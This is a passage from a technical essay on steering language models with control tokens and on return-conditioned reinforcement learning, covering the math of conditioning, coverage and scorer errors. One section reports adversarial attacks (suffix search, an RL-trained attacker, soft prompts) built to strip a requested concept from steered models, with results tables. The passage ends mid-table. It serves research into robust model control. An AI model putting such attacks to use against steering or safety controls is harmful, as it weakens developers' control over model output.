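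Labelling whole documents has its own drawbacks. If each sentence independently passes 90% of the time, and a document passes only if all its sentences do, only 12% of 20-sentence documents pass, so the "good" label favours short documents. In a corpus with equal numbers of one-sentence and 20-sentence documents, 88% of the "good" ones would have a single sentence. Labelling each sentence separately can preserve the mix of lengths, provided that the model ends its documents at the natural rate. Most sentences in a "bad" document may also be acceptable, which could help explain why labels on single segments worked better for Korbak and colleagues.

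They generated Python code by blocking only the "bad" token, which is nearly the same as inserting "good" before every line, except that the model can also end the file. Suppose that at the end of a line the model assigns a 5% probability to ending the file and 47.5% to each token. Blocking "bad" and rescaling the rest raises the probability of ending to 9.5%. Files therefore tend to end early where a style violation was likely.

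Blocking both tokens after the first segment, as they did for toxicity and personal information, produces a third distribution, because the model then has to continue with a sentence that has no token. In training, such sentences were a random 1% of the corpus, so they were no better or worse than the rest. The formal target for everything after the first sentence is therefore ordinary text, given what the model has already written. For the support replies, a perfect model would choose each opening half the time and then write a good second sentence only half the time.

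The toxicity scores in the experiment nevertheless stayed low. One reason may be that documents are consistent. If half of all writers produce "good" sentences 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a "good" first sentence raises the chance that the next one is good from 50% to 82%. The network may also have applied the first token to later sentences because it had seen so few sentences without their own token. The target distribution doesn't require this, so the low scores would then depend on how the network happened to generalise.

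### Inserting a token is an intervention

In the support replies, the label of the second sentence is evidence about the first. Someone who sees only that both labels of an archived reply are "good" can be 90% sure that the reply opens with thanks. A "good" token that a user inserts after the opening is no evidence about it, because the user would have inserted the same token after either opening. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe this as the difference between observing a variable and setting it. They write do(…) for a value that someone sets:

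p(thanks | good₁, good₂) = 0.9

p(thanks | good₁, do(good₂)) = 0.5

Their own example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. If the model sees the expert open box 1, it is right to predict a prize. But if the model picks box 1 at random and treats the choice as if the expert had made it, it again predicts the prize with certainty, when the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. In the correct calculation, the model's own choice is not evidence of where the prize is, and the model learns only from what it finds in the box.

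They also simulated a model that imitates an expert on five slot machines. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time, and that machine pays out 75% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. In three runs of 20 rounds, the model's own earlier choices counted as evidence about which machine was best, and in two of them the model settled on a worse machine. In three other runs, only the payouts counted as evidence, and each time the model ended up mostly choosing the best machine.

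Observing and setting lead to the same predictions if the text contains everything the original writer knew. The predictions differ when the writer knew something the model can't see. Suppose many customers write only "My parcel came today". Half of them received a broken item, which staff can check in their records. Staff apologise to these customers and thank the others. Raters accept 90% of the thank-you notes and 50% of the apologies.

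Among the "good" replies to this message, 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or 64%, are thank-you notes. A model that matches the target exactly will therefore thank 64% of these customers, although only half of them have an intact item. An ordinary model would thank 50%. Asking for a better reply has made a customer with a broken item more likely to get a cheerful one. The model samples correctly from p(x | good), but the "good" label is evidence about the parcel's condition only when staff wrote the reply.

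Ortega and colleagues make the general point that choosing a goal to condition on is itself an action, so it can introduce false information about hidden facts. (Chance events in the environment raise a similar problem.) They expect the effect to be negligible when the text is informative enough. If the customer mentions a crack in the screen, for example, the token adds no information about the parcel. The effect also does little harm when a model writes a story from scratch. A "good" token may shift the model's predictions towards those for a polite author, but there is no real author about whom they could be wrong.

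A language model's own earlier sentences are also actions. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu is cheeseburgers. The customer corrects it, saying the menu is tacos, but the assistant soon returns to cheeseburgers because its first answer still counts as evidence about the menu.

### The prompt as competing evidence

A control token is also only one item in the model's input, next to a prompt that may be much longer. This doesn't matter for the exact target distribution. With a hard threshold, a rejected continuation has probability zero after "good" for any prompt that can occur with "good". A trained network can still follow the prompt and give the token too little weight, and the training loss shows where this error is penalized only slightly.

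Let C be the text so far, F the label of the next segment and Y the segment itself. The best a model can do without the label is to predict the average over both labels, for an average loss of H(Y | C), the entropy or remaining uncertainty of the segment given the context. With the label, the lowest possible loss is H(Y | C, F). The gain from reading the token is the difference, which is the conditional mutual information between label and continuation:

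I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

Castillo and colleagues prove that a model can get below H(Y | C) only by letting its predictions depend on the label. By symmetry, the gain also equals H(F | C) − H(F | C, Y). Under a hard threshold, the finished segment determines its label, which makes the last term zero. The gain is then simply H(F | C), the uncertainty about the label before the segment begins. If the next segment is good with probability a:

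gain = −a · ln a − (1 − a) · ln(1 − a)

| Chance that the next segment is good | Gain from reading the token |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 10% | 0.325 |
| 1% | 0.056 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 |

The token therefore reduces the training loss least in the situations where a user most needs it. If only one sentence in a thousand is acceptable after a page of insults, using the token there lowers the loss by only 0.008. The network may still learn to use the token in neutral contexts, where the reduction is large, and then use it the same way after insults, but the loss after insults provides hardly any training signal for this.

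The same reasoning applies within a segment. The total gain from the label is the sum of the gains at each of the segment's tokens, and once the first few words have revealed the label, it no longer helps predict the rest. For example, if a prompt stops in the middle of an insult, the control token doesn't make the continuation any more predictable.

If a prompt never occurs with the "good" token, the formula breaks down altogether:

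p(x | prompt, good) = p(x, good | prompt) / p(good | prompt)

The numerator and the denominator are both zero, so the data define no target. The list of e-mail addresses that Korbak and colleagues' conditional model failed on is probably an example of this.

In a finite corpus, the same problem affects combinations that are rare but possible. If one in 10,000 continuations of some kind of prompt is good, and the corpus contains 500 such prompts, the expected number of good examples is 0.05, so the target distribution exists but the corpus probably contains no sample from it.

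A label for the whole document works worse than segment labels when the prompt contains a rejected sentence. One such sentence makes the whole document "bad", so the training data never pairs such a prompt with a document-level "good". With segment labels, an acceptable sentence that follows an insult can still be labelled "good", such as a moderator's warning or a journalist's comment on a quoted insult. A developer who switches to document labels to recover the look-ahead that segment labels lack loses those examples.

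### A control channel that the text cannot write to

Castillo and colleagues keep the control signal separate so that it doesn't have to compete with the text in this way. Their models, Mancelle-3B and Mancelle-400M, have a separate encoder network that reads only the control signal. The main network, the decoder, writes the text and can use the encoder's output at every layer. The encoder receives nothing from the decoder, so no prompt can change how it represents the signal.

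The signal describes what the next segment is about. To produce it, Castillo and colleagues ran each segment of about 256 tokens through Gemma-3-4b, an open Google model, and a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They processed each segment without its context so that the signal would contain information about that segment only. They filtered and grouped the autoencoder's 65,536 features into 844 units for the larger model. Mancelle-400M uses an earlier set of 2,074. For each segment, the encoder receives 1 to 48 units that are present and up to 48 that are absent, with the numbers chosen at random.

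They also made the text less predictable by cutting it at 15% of the boundaries between segments and shuffling what followed, so that a segment about tax law might follow one about cooking. At these joins, the absent units are those that the original continuation would have activated most strongly compared with the new one. The signal is more valuable here because context is little help in predicting an unrelated segment.

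The formula for the gain shows how much this could matter for "good" and "bad" tokens. Suppose 90% of all sentences are good, but only 0.1% of those that follow a page of insults are. Splicing 15% of the boundaries raises the share of good sentences after insults to about 13.6%, and the gain from reading the token from 0.008 to 0.40. It also supplies the combinations that were missing from the data. But over 99% of the good sentences after insults then come from unrelated documents, so the model would mostly learn to change the subject.

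In Castillo and colleagues' own comparison at the 400M scale, splicing strengthened steering by 12.2% at the highest setting and left fluency unchanged. It made little difference to robustness against adversarial prompts, a result they attribute mainly to the small models' weak instruction-following.

#### Steering and attacks

The tests ask a model to answer ordinary questions while working in an unrelated concept. Steered towards loans and mortgages, Mancelle-3B explained the price of Kobe beef in terms of credit risk and asset valuation. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction, and for fluency. The attacks add text to the question to remove the concept:

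- In the suffix search, a language model proposes up to eight new endings for the question.
- The trained attacker is a model that learns by reinforcement learning, over 40 steps, to write such endings.
- The soft prompt consists of four artificial tokens, which the attacker optimises with full access to the model's gradients.

The main comparison model is Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size. Castillo and colleagues finetuned it on the same kind of steered conversations as their own model, with prompts that either named the concept or described it by a list of feature units. They also prompted two much more heavily trained models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B. The table shows average concept scores before and after two of the attacks and, for the trained attacker, how many of the successfully steered concepts the attack broke.

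| Model and method | Suffix search | Trained attacker | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, control channel | 1.33 → 1.23 | 2 of 37 | 1.30 → 1.06 |
| Pythia, finetuned, concept in prompt | 1.66 → 1.41 | 21 of 47 | 1.66 → 0.56 |
| Pythia, finetuned, feature list in prompt | 1.26 → 0.92 | 11 of 33 | 1.23 → 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, prompted | 1.24 → 0.32 | 37 of 39 | 1.25 → 0.56 |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompted | 1.22 → 0.24 | 36 of 38 | 1.22 → 0.41 |

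The finetuned Pythia with the concept in its prompt steered more strongly than Mancelle-3B and still had the higher score after the suffix search. Castillo and colleagues note that the comparison favours the finetuned Pythia because it received the concept in the same form in training and in the test. Its score fell much more than Mancelle-3B's under the two stronger attacks. So finetuning on steered conversations can produce strong steering through the prompt alone, and the advantage of Mancelle-3B is that its steering withstands strong attacks better. Its answers were also less fluent, at 0.97 compared with 1.57 for the prompted Qwen model.

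All the attacks on Mancelle-3B used the highest steering setting, which limits what they can show about the channel. Without steering, the model predicts the next segment's features from the text so far and feeds its highest and lowest predictions to the encoder, so text can influence the signal indirectly. Steering mixes these predictions with the features of the requested concept. At the highest setting, the signal comes entirely from the concept, which left the attacks almost no way to act through the model's predictions. At half that strength, the channel hardly steered the model, with a concept score of 0.37 compared with 0.27 without steering.

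For a stricter comparison, Castillo and colleagues trained an ordinary 399-million-parameter model on the same data as Mancelle-400M. Steering Mancelle-400M through the channel gave a concept score of 1.51. The best method that kept the ordinary model fluent, a separate finetuning for each concept, reached 0.93. After the attacks, Mancelle-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50 and the ordinary model at most 0.83. But both models kept about the same proportion of their original scores, so at this size the result is evidence of stronger steering but not clearly of greater robustness.

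#### Limits of the design

The protection covers only attacks through ordinary text. Each token in Mancelle-3B also feeds a vector directly into 14 of the decoder's layers. When the soft-prompt attack could set those vectors freely, the concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38. An attacker who can subtract a concept's direction from the model's internal activity weakens the channel about as much as other steering methods. Castillo and colleagues also acknowledge that someone might manipulate the features the model predicts for itself, though they expect this to require access to its internals.

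Mancelle-3B also scored lower than the finetuned Pythia on a combined benchmark, 0.317 compared with 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute this gap to repeating 54 billion tokens of text nearly ten times. The gap was wider at the smaller size, 0.154 compared with 0.221. Labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would take around half as much computing power as the pretraining. Descriptions with a negation also failed, as describing the absence of a concept in words moved the model towards that concept.

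A signal informative enough for the network to rely on can also reveal the answer. An earlier version of Mancelle-3B scored 38% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, when it used its own predicted features, and 92% when it received the features of the correct text. Those features aren't available in normal use, and Castillo and colleagues show that conditioning on the model's own predictions can't lower the loss below that of a model without labels. Training with the signal does, however, make the network respond to it.

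The separate channel does not solve the look-ahead problem, because steering still supplies the features one segment at a time. It is also unclear how much of the robustness comes from the channel, because no comparison model was pretrained on text with the same features inserted as ordinary tokens. Such a model would be the closest equivalent to one trained with the "good" and "bad" tokens of Korbak and colleagues.

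## When asking for a high score produces one

Return-conditioned supervised learning, the approach behind the Decision Transformer, works like conditional training, except that the label is a number and the network predicts actions instead of words. The number is the total reward of a trajectory, a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. After training, a user asks the network for a high total. Researchers have studied in detail when the network then achieves that total, and much of what they found also applies to control tokens.

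In early tests, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) found in *RvS* that a plain two-layer network trained this way matched far more elaborate methods on simulated robotics and navigation, but did comparatively poorly when the data came from random actions. The theory that explains these strengths and weaknesses followed a year later.

### The old policy, reweighted

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the policy that the network would learn from unlimited data with a perfect fit. If R is the requested total and the old policy is the one that produced the data:

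new policy(action | state) = old policy(action | state) · p(R | state, action) / p(R | state)

This is the same rule as for the next token of a "good" text, with R in place of "good". If an action led to R twice as often as the average action in that state, conditioning on R makes it twice as likely. The formula uses only how often each action preceded R, so it can raise the probability of an action that preceded a high total but isn't a good way to get one.

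Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the new policy comes close to earning R under three assumptions:

- **Coverage:** from every starting state, at least a share α of the old policy's trajectories have the requested total.
- **Near-determinism:** every action in every state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and the probability of anything else is at most ε.
- **Consistency:** after each step, the request falls by the reward just earned.

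If a trajectory has H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, then:

requested total − average total earned ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

The bound is proportional to ε, so there is no shortfall when the environment is deterministic. In that case, requesting the highest achievable total gives an optimal policy, as long as the old policy sometimes earned that total.

The term 1/α appears because chance matters more when the requested total is rare. If a lucky event has probability ε at some step and only a share α of trajectories reach the total, lucky trajectories can make up about ε/α of the trajectories that reach it. One factor of H counts the steps at which a lucky event can occur, and the other is the most reward that a failure can lose. The 2 covers unusual events while the new policy is running, which the proof counts twice.

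Suppose a task has ten steps and ε is 0.001. If 10% of the trajectories have the requested total, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2, out of a possible total of 10. If only one trajectory in a thousand has it, the bound is about 100 and guarantees nothing.

### Lucky actions

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a single choice between two actions to show that requesting a high score can produce a low one. With the example's parameter ε set to 0.1, one action always pays 0.9, and the other pays 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. The old policy chose each action half the time. Every recorded total of 1 came from the second action, so a network asked for 1 always chooses that action. It earns 0.1 on average, compared with 0.5 for the old policy.

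Here α is 0.05, because half the choices were tickets and a tenth of those won. The bound is 0.1 × (20 + 2) × 1 = 2.2, while the actual shortfall is 0.9. More data would not help, because the network has learned the conditional distribution correctly. The result depends on which label the user conditions on:

| Condition | Share choosing the steady action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (old policy) | 50% | 0.50 |
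| Total is exactly 1 | 0% | 0.10 |
| Total is exactly 0.9 | 100% | 0.90 |
| Total is at least 0.5 | 91% | 0.83 |
| "Good", drawn with a probability equal to the reward | 90% | 0.82 |

A better request is not always available. In another of their examples, each action gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The better action gives 1 with probability 0.9, but the old policy chose it only 10% of the time. The worse action gives 1 with probability 0.1, and the old policy chose it the other 90% of the time. The two actions therefore produced a reward of 1 equally often, so a request for 1 selects each of them half the time. This raises the average reward from 0.18 to 0.5, but always choosing the better action would average 0.9.

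*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) states exactly when a request is reliable. Given the history of states and actions, the label must not help predict what the environment does next. In the lottery example, a total of 1 fails this test because it reveals that the ticket won. The difference between observing a label and inserting it causes the same problem when facts are hidden, as in the example of the customers' parcels.

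Their solution is to label each trajectory with the average total of a group that behaved similarly, instead of its own total. A network sorts trajectories into these groups, and an opposing objective removes any information from the groups that would help predict the environment's random events. In the lottery example, the labels would be 0.9 and 0.1, and a request for 0.9 would select the steady action.

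Paster and colleagues tested this on a gambling task, on Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and on the number puzzle 2048. The highest possible average score on each task was 1. A Decision Transformer conditioned on totals scored −0.02 on the gambling task, 0.80 on Connect Four and 0.57 on 2048, while the version with averaged labels scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.81. The robot model π*0.6 also avoids conditioning on the raw total, because its binary label depends on a separate network's estimate of how good an action was.

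#### Why a success label is safer than a high total

Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that conditioning on success can't lower the success rate, even when outcomes depend partly on chance. The result resembles the improvement theorem for guided policies. It requires an exact fit and a label with two values, success and failure. For a numerical reward between 0 and 1, Russo labels an outcome "success" with probability equal to the reward, as in the last row of the table. Raising the probability of success then also raises the average reward.

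The lottery example is consistent with this theorem, because requesting a total of exactly 1 raises the probability of earning exactly 1 from 5% to 10%. The harm arises because the user wanted a high average.

For a single choice, the relative gain equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their average. In the table's last row, the success rates are 0.9 and 0.1, so the variance is 0.16 and the squared average is 0.25. The gain is 64%, which raises the average from 0.5 to 0.82. The gain is very small when the success rates are close together. With two equally common actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, Russo calculates that conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

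A stricter threshold can produce larger gains, but it can also make the policy worse. Russo simulates 100 actions, of which 99 have an average reward of 0.5 and often give rewards close to 0 or 1. The remaining action reliably gives a reward of about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds work much better than labels drawn in proportion to reward, because the reliable action nearly always passes and the others often fail. If the threshold is too high, however, mostly the volatile actions pass, and the new policy is worse than the old one.

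### High totals that the data rarely contain

Coverage is still necessary when the task is deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which the first action leads to one of two branches. On the good branch, each step can give a reward of 1, but the old policy takes the rewarded action only 10% of the time. On the bad branch, each step can give a reward of 0.5, and the old policy takes the rewarded action half the time. On either branch, the rewards end the first time the policy takes a different action.

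A total of 3 takes three rewarded actions in a row on the good branch, or six on the bad branch. The old policy is about 16 times as likely to complete the six as the three, so a request for 3 mostly selects the bad branch. Only totals above H/2 are impossible on the bad branch. With H = 20 steps, at most about one in 10 billion of the old policy's trajectories totals more than 10, and every two steps added to H make totals above H/2 ten times rarer.

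Dynamic programming, the usual alternative, estimates the value of each state, working back from later states to earlier ones. It needs examples of each good action, but they can come from different trajectories. Since the old policy takes the rewarded action a tenth of the time, a modest amount of data contains plenty of examples.

Rare totals also make an imperfect fit more costly. In a second theorem, Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the reward lost through training error by:

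(C/α) · H² · √(2L)

L is the network's average divergence from the ideal policy over all totals in the data. C limits how much more often the new policy visits any state than the old one did. With α = 0.01, the same average divergence permits ten times the loss that it does with α = 0.1. This is the same problem for actions as arises for text when a low average loss coexists with a poor fit to a rare "good" label.

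Imitating only the highest-scoring trajectories, which corresponds to filtering text, has similar guarantees and similar problems with rare totals. As with filtered text, the network can't learn from the rejected data, but it has a simpler function to learn because it needn't represent bad behaviour.

#### Combining parts of different trajectories

Suppose every recorded trip from A to C ends with a wrong turn at C, while every trip from B to C continues to the goal. The data contain both halves of a route from A to the goal, but no single trip follows the whole route. Reaching the goal from A therefore has probability zero in the data, and the formula doesn't define a policy for that request. Dynamic programming can join the two halves, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return-conditioned learning can't do this in general, even with unlimited data.

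Experiments on simulated navigation tested whether two kinds of trained network might still generalise to the missing combination. A network that looked only at the current position nearly matched dynamic programming when most trips from the starting area led towards the goal. It failed when the data also included trips that went the other way, which suggests that it had succeeded earlier by following the usual route. A Decision Transformer, which reads the whole history, failed in both cases. No trip in its training data with that beginning had reached the goal, so it reproduced the continuation it was trained on.

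The choice of label also matters. On standard benchmarks in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that conditioning on rewards did much worse than dynamic programming. Emmons and colleagues conditioned on the goal's location instead and outperformed every dynamic programming method they compared. The location gives the network more information about where to go than a total reward of 1 does, although using it requires knowing how the task defines success.

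Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, fix the method by dropping the consistency assumption. At every step, their system requests the highest remaining total that any recorded trajectory achieved from the current state. At C, it would request the total earned by the trips from B, even after arriving from A. For finite data, a second model estimates this total. Liu, Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as any that follows the original consistency rule. A version that looks several steps ahead can find the best policy that the data support, something that previously required dynamic programming.

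This repair addresses missing combinations but does not correct for luck. In the lottery example, the highest recorded total is 1, so requesting that total would again select the ticket.

### Requests beyond anything in the data

Schmidhuber's original proposal let a user request more reward than the system had ever obtained. For such requests p(R | state) is zero, so the formula does not cover them, and the network's behaviour depends on how it generalises.

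Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, requested increasingly high total rewards on a simulated walking robot task. When most of the training trajectories were poor, the performance of the simple network from *RvS* peaked near the best recorded total and then dropped sharply. A Decision Transformer's performance stayed level. The researchers suspected that the requested total, which enters a transformer as a separate token, was not affecting the model's actions. To test this, they merged the total and the state into one input, so that the total was more likely to affect the actions. Performance then followed the request more closely and fell quickly once the request went beyond the data.

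If performance stays stable under an extreme request, the request may not be affecting the network's output. The same insensitivity makes a control token weak when a long prompt conflicts with it.

Nguyen and colleagues changed training by giving trajectories with high totals more weight and by sometimes raising the label on a good trajectory above the highest recorded total without changing its actions. The second change teaches the network to respond to requests above that total with the best behaviour in its training data. On simulated locomotion tasks, the complete method improved the simple network's performance by 18%. It improved the Decision Transformer's by 8%, mainly through the weighting, since that model was already stable.

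The actual total can differ from the requested one even when the request is within the range of the data. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem on near-deterministic environments to continuous rewards and finite data. It shows that the gap between the two totals consists mainly of a small systematic error and a random error that shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories. The random error varies smoothly with the request, so measuring the results of a few requests helps predict the results of similar ones.

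Their method uses this to tune requests for both reward and safety cost, a running total of unsafe events. It starts with a request known to be safe and tries another only if the predicted cost is very likely to stay within the limit. Without tuning, requesting a cost equal to the limit led to violations in two of nine robotics tasks, and the cost reached 2.2 times the limit in the worse case. Tuning kept the average cost within the limit in all nine. Wachi and colleagues note that tuning finds a nearly optimal request for the trained policy, but the policy itself may be far from optimal.

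### Repeating the procedure

Users can also have the new policy collect fresh data and train again. Whether this helps depends on which requests they use to collect the data. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, divide each round into two steps. Pooling data from several requests averages the policies for those requests, and conditioning then reweights the average. Reweighting improves on the average policy, but averaging can lose more reward than reweighting gains. In a simple example with two tasks, one round reduced the reward by about 13%. They also prove that in some cases every further round makes the result worse.

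The same thing can happen with control tokens. Suppose a model writes polite replies 90% of the time after "good" and 10% of the time after "bad", and raters approve 80% of polite replies and 20% of rude ones. A company generates equally many replies with each token, has them rated, and trains a new model on the new labels. Half of the pooled replies are polite, and so are 80% of the approved ones, so the share of polite replies after "good" falls from 90% to 80%. If the company instead generates replies with "good" alone, that share rises to 97%.

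*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that, when data are collected with a single request for success, repeated exact conditioning approaches the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes took, since conditioning cannot introduce new ones. In the example where the better action had been rare, a second round would raise its share from 50% to 90%, and a third to 99%. Progress is slower when the actions are similar. With success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, the better action would need 230 rounds to reach a share of 99%. Brun and Sun regard slow progress as partly an advantage, because the policy changes gradually and keeps some variety.

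*Upside-down* methods, which collect data with many different requests, have weaker guarantees. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that their policies and values are continuous, in a precisely defined sense, at deterministic environments. Very small amounts of randomness in the environment therefore change them only slightly, both after a finite number of rounds and in the long run.

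### What carries over to text

When a language model writes a single response, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Appending a token always has the same result, so the environment is deterministic. The model's sampling is random, but this randomness belongs to the policy and doesn't count towards ε. If a fixed function scores the finished response, ε is zero, because a response that got "good" in the data would get "good" again.

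Russo's analysis confirms that text has an advantage here. In general, a policy trained on successful trajectories may reach different states from those in its training data, because it can't reproduce the chance events that led to them. For text, an exact copy of the successful policy visits the same states equally often. Russo bounds the difference in success rate between the trained model and this exact copy by √(Δ/2), where Δ is the trained model's excess loss per successful text. With a hard label, the exact copy always succeeds, so Δ = 0.02 guarantees a success rate of at least 90%. The analysis of next-token loss gives a tighter bound on rule-breaking output, which guarantees at least 98%.

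Such a small excess loss is hard to reach. If Δ is 2, about 3% of the total loss of 60 in the earlier twenty-token example, Russo's bound guarantees nothing, and the stricter bound guarantees a success rate of only 14%. Even when scores are deterministic, so that a high score cannot be due to luck, the guarantee is weak unless the model fits the data very closely.

Coverage also remains a problem. For a single "good" token, α is the acceptance mass for the prompt. If a proof needs ten steps and the prior gets each one right independently 10% of the time, only one proof in 10 billion is correct. The data will almost certainly contain no proof labeled "good", even though they contain many correct versions of each step. Labeling individual steps would supply "good" examples, but it would bring back the look-ahead problem.

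Like the Decision Transformer that failed to combine trips, a language model reads everything that came before. If every text in a corpus that starts with a certain argument ends badly, the target for a high-scoring continuation of that argument is again undefined. Large language models learn from far more varied data than the navigation networks did, so they may produce a good continuation anyway, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

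A two-valued token has the advantage that users can't request more than "good". With numerical scores or graded labels, they can request a level higher than any in the training data. If no training text scored above 8 out of 10, training doesn't define what a request for 10 should produce, and a fluent answer doesn't show that the model has treated the 10 as a request for higher quality.

#### Where chance returns

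Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks that involve chance, because nobody can fully predict the other person's replies. Suppose a program labels whole customer-service conversations by whether the customer ended up satisfied. Some will be labeled "good" because the customer was patient or already knew the solution. A model conditioned on "good" may then imitate curt replies that only worked with such customers, and the token won't make the next customer patient.

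Using tools doesn't always add randomness. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that mathematical problems with a symbolic checker and code with deterministic tests stay deterministic over several turns. But a search engine or other outside service may respond differently to the same request, which adds randomness beyond the model's own sampling. If the service also changes between training and use, even a label averaged over many past attempts may no longer describe what an action achieves.

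When ratings are noisy, asking for a high score can produce a response that usually gets a low one. Suppose a plain answer always gets four stars, while a joke gets five stars from a fifth of raters and one star from the rest. If each text is rated once, every five-star label belongs to a joke, so a model asked for five stars will always write a joke and average 1.8 stars.

Noise does less harm when the label has only two values. The graded labels in the company's archive depended on which rater judged a reply, yet conditioning on "good" still raised the approval rate. The company could make the labels depend less on luck by having several people rate each reply and averaging their ratings, much as Paster and colleagues did with trajectories. The joke would then get about 1.8 stars and the plain answer 4, so requesting the highest label would select the plain answer.

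## What "good" means when the scoring function makes mistakes

Averaging several ratings reduces random error in a label, but it can't correct a mistake that all the raters share or that an automatic scorer makes every time. The control token records the scorer's label, so even a model that matches p(x | good) exactly will generate the kind of text that the scorer labeled good, which may differ from the text people want.

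To keep the two apart, suppose every text is in fact either harmful or harmless, whatever the scorer decides. The share of harmful text after conditioning is:

p(harmful | good) = p(harmful) · p(good | harmful) / Z

Here p(good | harmful) is the scorer's miss rate. Suppose 5% of a corpus is harmful, and the scorer flags 90% of the harmful text and 2% of the harmless text. It then accepts harmful text equal to 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of the corpus and harmless text equal to 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%. Z, the accepted fraction of the corpus, is 0.936, and the harmful share of the target is 0.005 / 0.936, or about 0.53%.

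Conditioning on "good" removes about nine tenths of the harm, and the rest is the kind the scorer misses. If the scorer catches all open insults but no veiled threats, and labels 93.6% of the corpus "good", a perfect model will never write an open insult after "good", but its veiled threats will be 1 / 0.936, or about 1.07, times as common as in the corpus.

Testing the output with the same scorer can't reveal the scorer's mistakes, because every sample from the exact target would pass. Korbak and colleagues used the same scoring functions to label the training text and to test the models. Their results therefore measure how well the models' output matched the scorers' labels, and provide little evidence about harm that the scorers miss.

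### Errors in both directions

The scorer in the example also wrongly flags 1.9% of the corpus, so about 30% of the text labelled "bad" is harmless. As a model improves, these false alarms make up a larger share of what the scorer flags. If the model's harmful output falls from 5% to 0.5% and the scorer's error rates stay the same, only 18% of the flagged samples are harmful.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compared automatic toxicity scores with human ratings of detoxified models' output. After strong measures against toxicity, most samples with a high automatic score were false positives, and mentions of identity groups were especially common among them. A control token based on such a scorer would teach a model that harmless text about these groups is "bad", and the model would write less of it after "good".

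#### A different mix of subjects

The figure of 0.53% is an average over the corpus, but users don't ask for subjects in the corpus's proportions. Suppose 5% of the corpus is about home remedies for serious illnesses. Much of this text is harmful, and all the scorer's misses are in it:

| Subject | Harmful in the corpus | Harmful text that the scorer misses | Harmful after "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
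| Home remedies | 40% | 25% | 14.5% |
| Everything else | 3.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole corpus | 5% | 10% | 0.53% |

If half of all requests are about home remedies, 7.3% of the output will be harmful, even though neither the model nor the scorer has changed.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, found a similar dependence on prompts in models that generate images. They trained one model only on images that a safety classifier had not judged unsafe. About 1% of the model's images were unsafe with ordinary prompts, compared with 16.6% on a test set in which nine out of ten prompts were adversarial. Removing every training image that any of four classifiers flagged lowered the latter figure only to 13.6%.

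Friedrich and colleagues argue that missed images can't explain the remainder, because a majority of the classifiers not used for filtering labeled only 1.0% of the filtered corpus unsafe. They suspect that the model combines harmless elements into unsafe pictures. This is plausible, but the low percentage doesn't rule out missed images as the cause. As in the home remedies example, a small share of missed material could have a large effect if it is concentrated in the subjects of the adversarial prompts.

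#### Adding more scorers

A second scorer helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two scorers have the same error rates and their errors are independent given the text's true quality, requiring text to pass both lowers the harmful share of passing text from 0.53% to 0.055%. If the second scorer misses exactly the same harmful texts as the first, the share doesn't fall.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calculate the effect of partial overlap for yes-or-no questions. In their model, m scorers each give a normally distributed amount of evidence for the correct answer, with a mean of 1, a variance of σ² and a correlation of η between any two scorers. The best combination is right with probability Φ(√A), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and:

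A = m / (σ² · [1 + η(m − 1)])

With σ² = 1, a single scorer is right 84% of the time. Nine uncorrelated scorers are right 99.9% of the time, but nine with a correlation of 0.5 are right only 91% of the time, and adding more cannot raise this above about 92%. Wang and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples of known quality to choose the weights for each scorer and the prior. A scorer that tends to score wrong answers higher than right ones can get a negative weight.

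### What a stricter threshold selects

Tightening the threshold often works. If the scorer in the first example flagged 99% of harmful text and 20% of harmless text, the harmful share would fall to 0.07%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used this approach to remove discussion of AI from a training corpus. Its keyword rules were designed to miss as little as possible, even if they also caught unrelated text. They caught most references to AI systems and nearly all negative portrayals of AI, and flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. Models trained on the filtered data did about as well on capability benchmarks as the others in the study.

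The trouble begins when the highest scores belong to text that the scorer overrates. Each score is the sum of true quality and an error, and a threshold selects for both. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers:

| Answer | Prior | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
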